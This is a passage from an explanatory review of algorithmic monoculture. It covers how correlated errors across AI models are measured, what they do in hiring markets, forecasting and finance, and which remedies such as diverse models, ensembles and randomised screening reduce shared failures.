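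A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, such as how often people get each question wrong, would help. Agreement beyond what this measure predicts would then be specific to machines. But people differ from one another, so researchers would have to decide which people to test.

### Choosing a null model

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers use theory to decide in advance which kinds of agreement they regard as ordinary. Agreement due to overall ability or question difficulty is a common choice. Including agreement due to a shared architecture or training method is more debatable, because that may be what the researchers are studying. They also advise choosing varied models from different developers and questions that cover all the skills the benchmark is meant to test.

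Researchers should then repeat the measurement with every null model they consider reasonable. If the results agree, the conclusion is fairly secure. If they don't, researchers should look for a pattern that explains the difference, as Jo and colleagues did with the clusters on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

The best choice also depends on how the result will be used. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes needs to know how often both are wrong about the same patient, regardless of whether difficulty or shared training is the cause. Toups and colleagues make a similar point about people whom every system fails. By contrast, someone who wants to know whether common training data is making models converge needs a null model that accounts for difficulty or, better, an experiment that changes the data.

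### Correlated forecasting errors

The choice of baseline causes similar problems outside multiple-choice tests. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, for the probability of events in 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. The error is

e = p − o

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

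This conclusion goes further than the correlation allows. Both errors subtract the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. For forecasts that have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation between errors is

r = Var(o) / [Var(o) + Var(p)]

If half of the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, Var(o) is 0.25, Var(p) is 0.04, and r is 0.86. Two people who made up their forecasts at random could therefore have a higher error correlation than these models. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect, and so would a human baseline calculated in the same way from the same questions. Kim and colleagues subtract the same human rating of each CV from both models' scores, so their correlations have the same weakness.

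The models' shared bias is a better sign of similarity. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias does not affect the correlation, which leaves out average errors.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the combined human forecast moved towards what the models would later predict. But it also moved towards the actual outcome, and after Spiro accounted for that, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

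Spiro then compared the subjects on which people and models made their largest errors. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, which Spiro takes as a sign that models learned human biases from their training data. With only five subjects, neither correlation was statistically significant. Metaculus forecasters are also unlikely to copy a model, because their combined forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best of the three models.

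## When shared failures do harm, and what reduces them

The harm from a shared failure depends partly on what the systems decide. An employer has limited vacancies, so an applicant rejected by mistake usually loses the job to another applicant, whereas a hospital can give every patient a correct diagnosis. Researchers have mostly used mathematical models and simulations to look for harm to employers, rejected applicants and financial markets.

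### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person, using either their own staff's ranking of the candidates or a vendor's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but the staff rankings are independent of each other. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

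Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Under the Mallows model, one of the forms of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. If φ is 2 for each firm's staff, every extra pair in the wrong order halves the probability, and the whole ranking is right 38% of the time. If φ is 2.15 for the vendor, its ranking is right 41% of the time. These are the average values of the person a firm hires:

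| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 2.272 | 2.233 |

Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore buy it and average 2.233, less than the 2.241 they would average if neither bought it.

The firm that hires first gains from the vendor's accuracy, averaging 2.466 instead of 2.429. The firm that hires second loses more than the first gains, averaging 2.000 instead of 2.054. Its loss comes from cases in which the first firm wrongly takes the middle candidate, leaving the best and the worst. A fresh staff ranking puts the best above the worst 76% of the time, but the vendor's ranking does so in 68% of these cases, because a ranking with one mistake is more likely to contain others.

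### How large the loss can be

The firms in this example lose only 0.4% of the total value of their hires, and a slightly more accurate vendor would remove the loss. With φ at 2.25, the vendor's ranking is right 42% of the time and both firms are better off sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also modest. In one, with three firms and four candidates, the average value falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another, with two firms and normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%.

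The effect also depends on the form of the errors. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, once the first candidate has been hired, the rest of the list is exactly as good as a fresh ranking. Sharing then does no harm, and firms do best with the most accurate ranking. With some other forms of error, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own. The hiring model therefore shows that sharing can reduce the quality of hiring, but not that it does in practice.

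In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and rankings. The best total value the firms could get by coordinating their choice of rankings is at most twice the total in an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original model.)

The proof starts with the people the firms would hire if they coordinated to get the best total value. In the equilibrium, when each firm's turn comes, the person it would have hired under coordination has either already been hired by another firm or is still available. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total must also be at least half of it. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half, and the firms could have expected to get at least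 that much by switching rankings one at a time. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so their actual hires must be worth at least as much.

The limit requires that no hire has a negative value and that each ranking is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A biased algorithm could break the second condition by regularly placing weaker candidates above stronger ones. If the right order is still at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

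1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

or about 2.6 when δ is 0.2. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

These results concern the value of the people hired, not what happens to those rejected. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned in 2022 that a shared algorithm could shut the same people out of an entire field. Bommasani and colleagues took up this concern in *Picking on the Same Person*. A rejected applicant has a real chance elsewhere when employers use different algorithms, but may not when they all use the same one.

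In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan object that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, C is left out when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or one third. If they use separate algorithms, there are 36 pairs of rankings. C is left out when the first firm ranks someone else first (four of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks the other remaining candidate above C (three of its six). That happens in 12 of the 36 pairs, so C's chance of being left out is still one third.

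If each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, separate algorithms would lead to more hiring than a shared one, but only if firms could create more jobs. Sharing an algorithm could still change who goes without a job. If every available algorithm ranked all the members of some group last, a shared algorithm would be certain to exclude a group, while separate ones might not. But separate algorithms can also exclude a whole group that none of them ranks last.

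The critics' best reply is that access to interviews matters as well as the number of jobs. Creel argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human considers them. A person usually takes one job but can have 20 interviews, so the same number of interviews can be spread across many applicants or few. In the simulated job market described earlier, the number of interviews was the same whether employers all used one model or a mixture, but far more applicants got no interview when they all used one.

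Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but they doubt it is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They compare screening to a sports season, where a team that misses the playoffs still began with a chance of winning the championship. They underrate interviews, because an interviewer may notice something the algorithm missed, so interviewing a wider range of applicants could change who gets hired.

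The other part of the reply is that many years without work are much worse for a person than one. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a good algorithm takes account of new qualifications and experience, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire their top choices, A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is left out again.

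This shows that separate algorithms can reject the same applicant, but not how often they do. Repeated rejections are more likely when employers share an applicant's data as well as an algorithm, as pymetrics' clients did.

### When places are not limited

The argument about a fixed number of jobs also applies to college places and, roughly, to loans, since lenders have limited money. It doesn't apply when one person's success takes nothing from anyone else. Suppose two diagnostic models each miss 10 of 100 tumours. If they miss the same ten, using the second model to check the first finds none of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second model finds nine of the ten on average, and no other patient is worse off.

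Speech recognition is similar, since nobody benefits when another person's voice assistant fails to understand them. In these cases, shared failures increase the total harm and affect who suffers it.

Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where nothing stops every jury from choosing the same actor. They expect competition to limit this, because viewers would lose interest in ceremonies with identical results. Drug companies have a similar reason to avoid pursuing the same compound, which only one of them could patent. But a hospital gains nothing if the tumours it misses differ from those a neighbouring hospital misses.

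### Who gains in a large job market

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) lets applicants choose between employers, as real applicants do, which Kleinberg and Raghavan's model leaves out. Each firm sees an applicant's true value v plus a random error X, which is the same for every firm if they share an algorithm and different for each if they use separate ones. Firms make offers to everyone whose v + X is above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cut-off settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

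Suppose that true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors from −0.5 to 0.5, and that 25 firms have jobs for half of the applicants. Peng and Garg's formulas then give these chances:

| Applicant's true value | Any job, shared algorithm | First-choice job, shared algorithm | Any job, separate algorithms | First-choice job, separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | almost 100% | 34% |
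| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The cut-off is 0.5 with a shared algorithm and 0.96 with separate ones, because separate algorithms give each applicant 25 chances of a lucky score. No scoring error is large enough to lift someone worth 0.4 above 0.96, so firms hire better people when they use separate algorithms. With a shared algorithm, everyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm and can take their first choice. This gives strong applicants a better chance of their favourite job but a greater risk of having none, while weaker applicants do better under the shared algorithm.

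Applying to more firms improves an applicant's chances only if the firms use separate algorithms. Separate algorithms can therefore favour people with more money. Peng and Garg note that students who applied to 15 or more American colleges through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

Peng and Garg tested their predictions on census data, using simple models that predicted income from two facts about each person. Five simulated firms each had 1,000 jobs to fill. Firms that used five different models hired more accurately than firms sharing any one of the five in 47 of 50 trials for Texas, but in only 19 of 50 for California. In all 50 Texas trials, applicants got jobs they liked more when firms shared a model.

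The advantage for firms also depends on large errors being rare. Peng and Garg later found that when large errors are common, separate algorithms choose almost at random in a large market, because an applicant's highest score then depends mostly on luck.

### What a shared algorithm may never learn

The result for separate algorithms illustrates the "wisdom of crowds", in which many independent judgements together are better than one. Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that shared algorithms may not explore enough. An employer finds out how good a worker is only by hiring them, so if an algorithm wrongly rejects someone, the evidence needed to correct the error may never be collected.

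Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with people who choose repeatedly between two options and always pick the one with the better record. Suppose the better option has succeeded in one of five attempts through bad luck, and the worse one in three of six. Everyone who sees this record picks the worse option, and nobody tries the better one again unless the worse one's success rate falls below 20%. If several groups keep separate records, one group may have better luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate ones to leave people wrong about which option is better.

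Firms can't all hire the same person, so they have to explore somewhat in any case. Separate algorithms still did better in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, but these simulations assume that firms always choose whoever looks best at the time. Many online platforms deliberately try out lower-ranked results, and even small differences between users can produce enough exploration.

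Language models may lose information in a similar way when they learn from model-written text. In a 2025 experiment, researchers divided a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models, then trained them on their own output for ten rounds. More diverse groups did better in the long run, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. Dividing the data leaves each model less to learn from, which presumably explains why fewer models were better at first.

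### Correlated decisions in finance

Financial firms affect one another through prices. If many funds sell at once because they use the same model, the price falls for everyone, including funds that had no reason to sell. Suppose n funds each place buy or sell orders with a standard deviation of s, and any two funds' orders have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their combined orders is

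s√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If 100 funds each place orders with a standard deviation of £1 million, the standard deviation of their combined orders is £10 million if the orders are independent, £51 million if ρ is 0.25 and £100 million if all the funds act identically. Even a modest correlation can therefore make the market much less stable.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives its Financial Policy Committee's views on AI, including possible benefits such as better decisions by firms. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* (2025) lists correlated behaviour among the risks. According to banks.am's *Bank of England highlights AI's potential threats to financial stability* (2025), the committee was also concerned about firms relying on the same few models and about flaws that could lead them to misjudge their exposure to losses.

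Central banks are now studying these risks in simulations. In April 2026 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, announced a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) lists the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners.

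Early experiments don't all point towards more herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic investor experiments using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information and less on market trends than people did, which could mean fewer price bubbles. But explicitly telling the models to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

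In 2026, researchers at the European Central Bank compared simple reinforcement-learning algorithms with language models. The algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to this, though their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. The risk therefore depends on the type of model and its instructions, as well as on how many firms use it.

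### Ways to reduce shared failures

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base models | Systems may inherit different flaws | Mixed | Buying and testing another model, which may be less accurate |
| Different training data | One dataset may cover people another misses | Proofs, and experiments with small models | Collecting more data, or giving each model less |
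| Ensembles | Averaging cancels independent errors | Proofs and simulations | Running every model and collecting all the data they use |
| Randomised decisions | People below the cut-off get some chance | Mostly theoretical | Giving some places to people with lower scores |

Cohen and colleagues show when different base models should help. Let q be the chance that a system adapted from a particular base model fails a certain person, and suppose that adaptation is otherwise independent. The chance that k systems all fail that person is

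- the average of qᵏ over possible base models, if the systems share one
- (the average of q)ᵏ, if each system has an independently trained one.

The chance that two systems both fail is never smaller when they share a base model than when they use separate ones. If half of the possible base models give a 2% chance of failure and half give 38%, two systems with a shared base model both fail 7.2% of the time, compared with 4% for two systems with separate ones. If every base model gives a 20% chance, sharing makes no difference. In practice, systems from different vendors may not fail independently, so a buyer needs to test both on the same cases.

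Retraining a model on the same data with new random numbers is cheaper than collecting new data, and it works well against failures caused by those numbers. If each model has a 10% chance of failing a certain person for this reason, five models will all fail that person about 0.001% of the time. But retraining can't fix failures caused by people missing from the data. If 10% of possible datasets contain nobody like that person, training on independent datasets reduces the chance of a shared failure from 10% to 1% with two datasets and 0.0001% with six. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

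They also identify a condition under which retraining does help. An algorithm is replicable on a given case if, with its random numbers held fixed, it usually gives the same answer whichever sample it trains on. If ρ is the largest chance that two samples lead to different answers, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that k retrained models all fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and five models, the result is 0.03%. But such algorithms can need so much data that Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to train a few models on separate parts of a larger dataset.

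Ensembles use diversity differently, by combining several models' scores into one. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ and the errors have a correlation of r, the average of k scores has an error of

σ√(r + (1 − r)/k)

For 25 models with σ at 0.5, this is 0.10 if the errors are independent but 0.39 if r is 0.6. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, which assumed independent errors, firms that shared an ensemble hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and clearly better people than firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm. An ensemble reduces the number of mistakes, but the remaining ones are just as concentrated, because firms that share it still all reject the same people.

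Randomisation addresses that concentration directly, and Creel favours it for screening job applications. Suppose 20 employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each interviews 25. If they all take the top 25, the other 75 people get no interviews. If each employer takes the top 20 and draws five more at random from the remaining 80, about 22 people get none. The drawback is that a fifth of the interviews go to people who mostly have lower scores than those they replace.

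Some supporters of randomising also argue that fairness requires giving everyone with a claim to a job some chance of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this holds when some applicants are better qualified than others. Employers have a practical reason to try randomising, since it can help them find people their algorithm underrates. It makes little sense for diagnosis. A hospital would do better to run two different systems and have a doctor examine the cases where the results differ.
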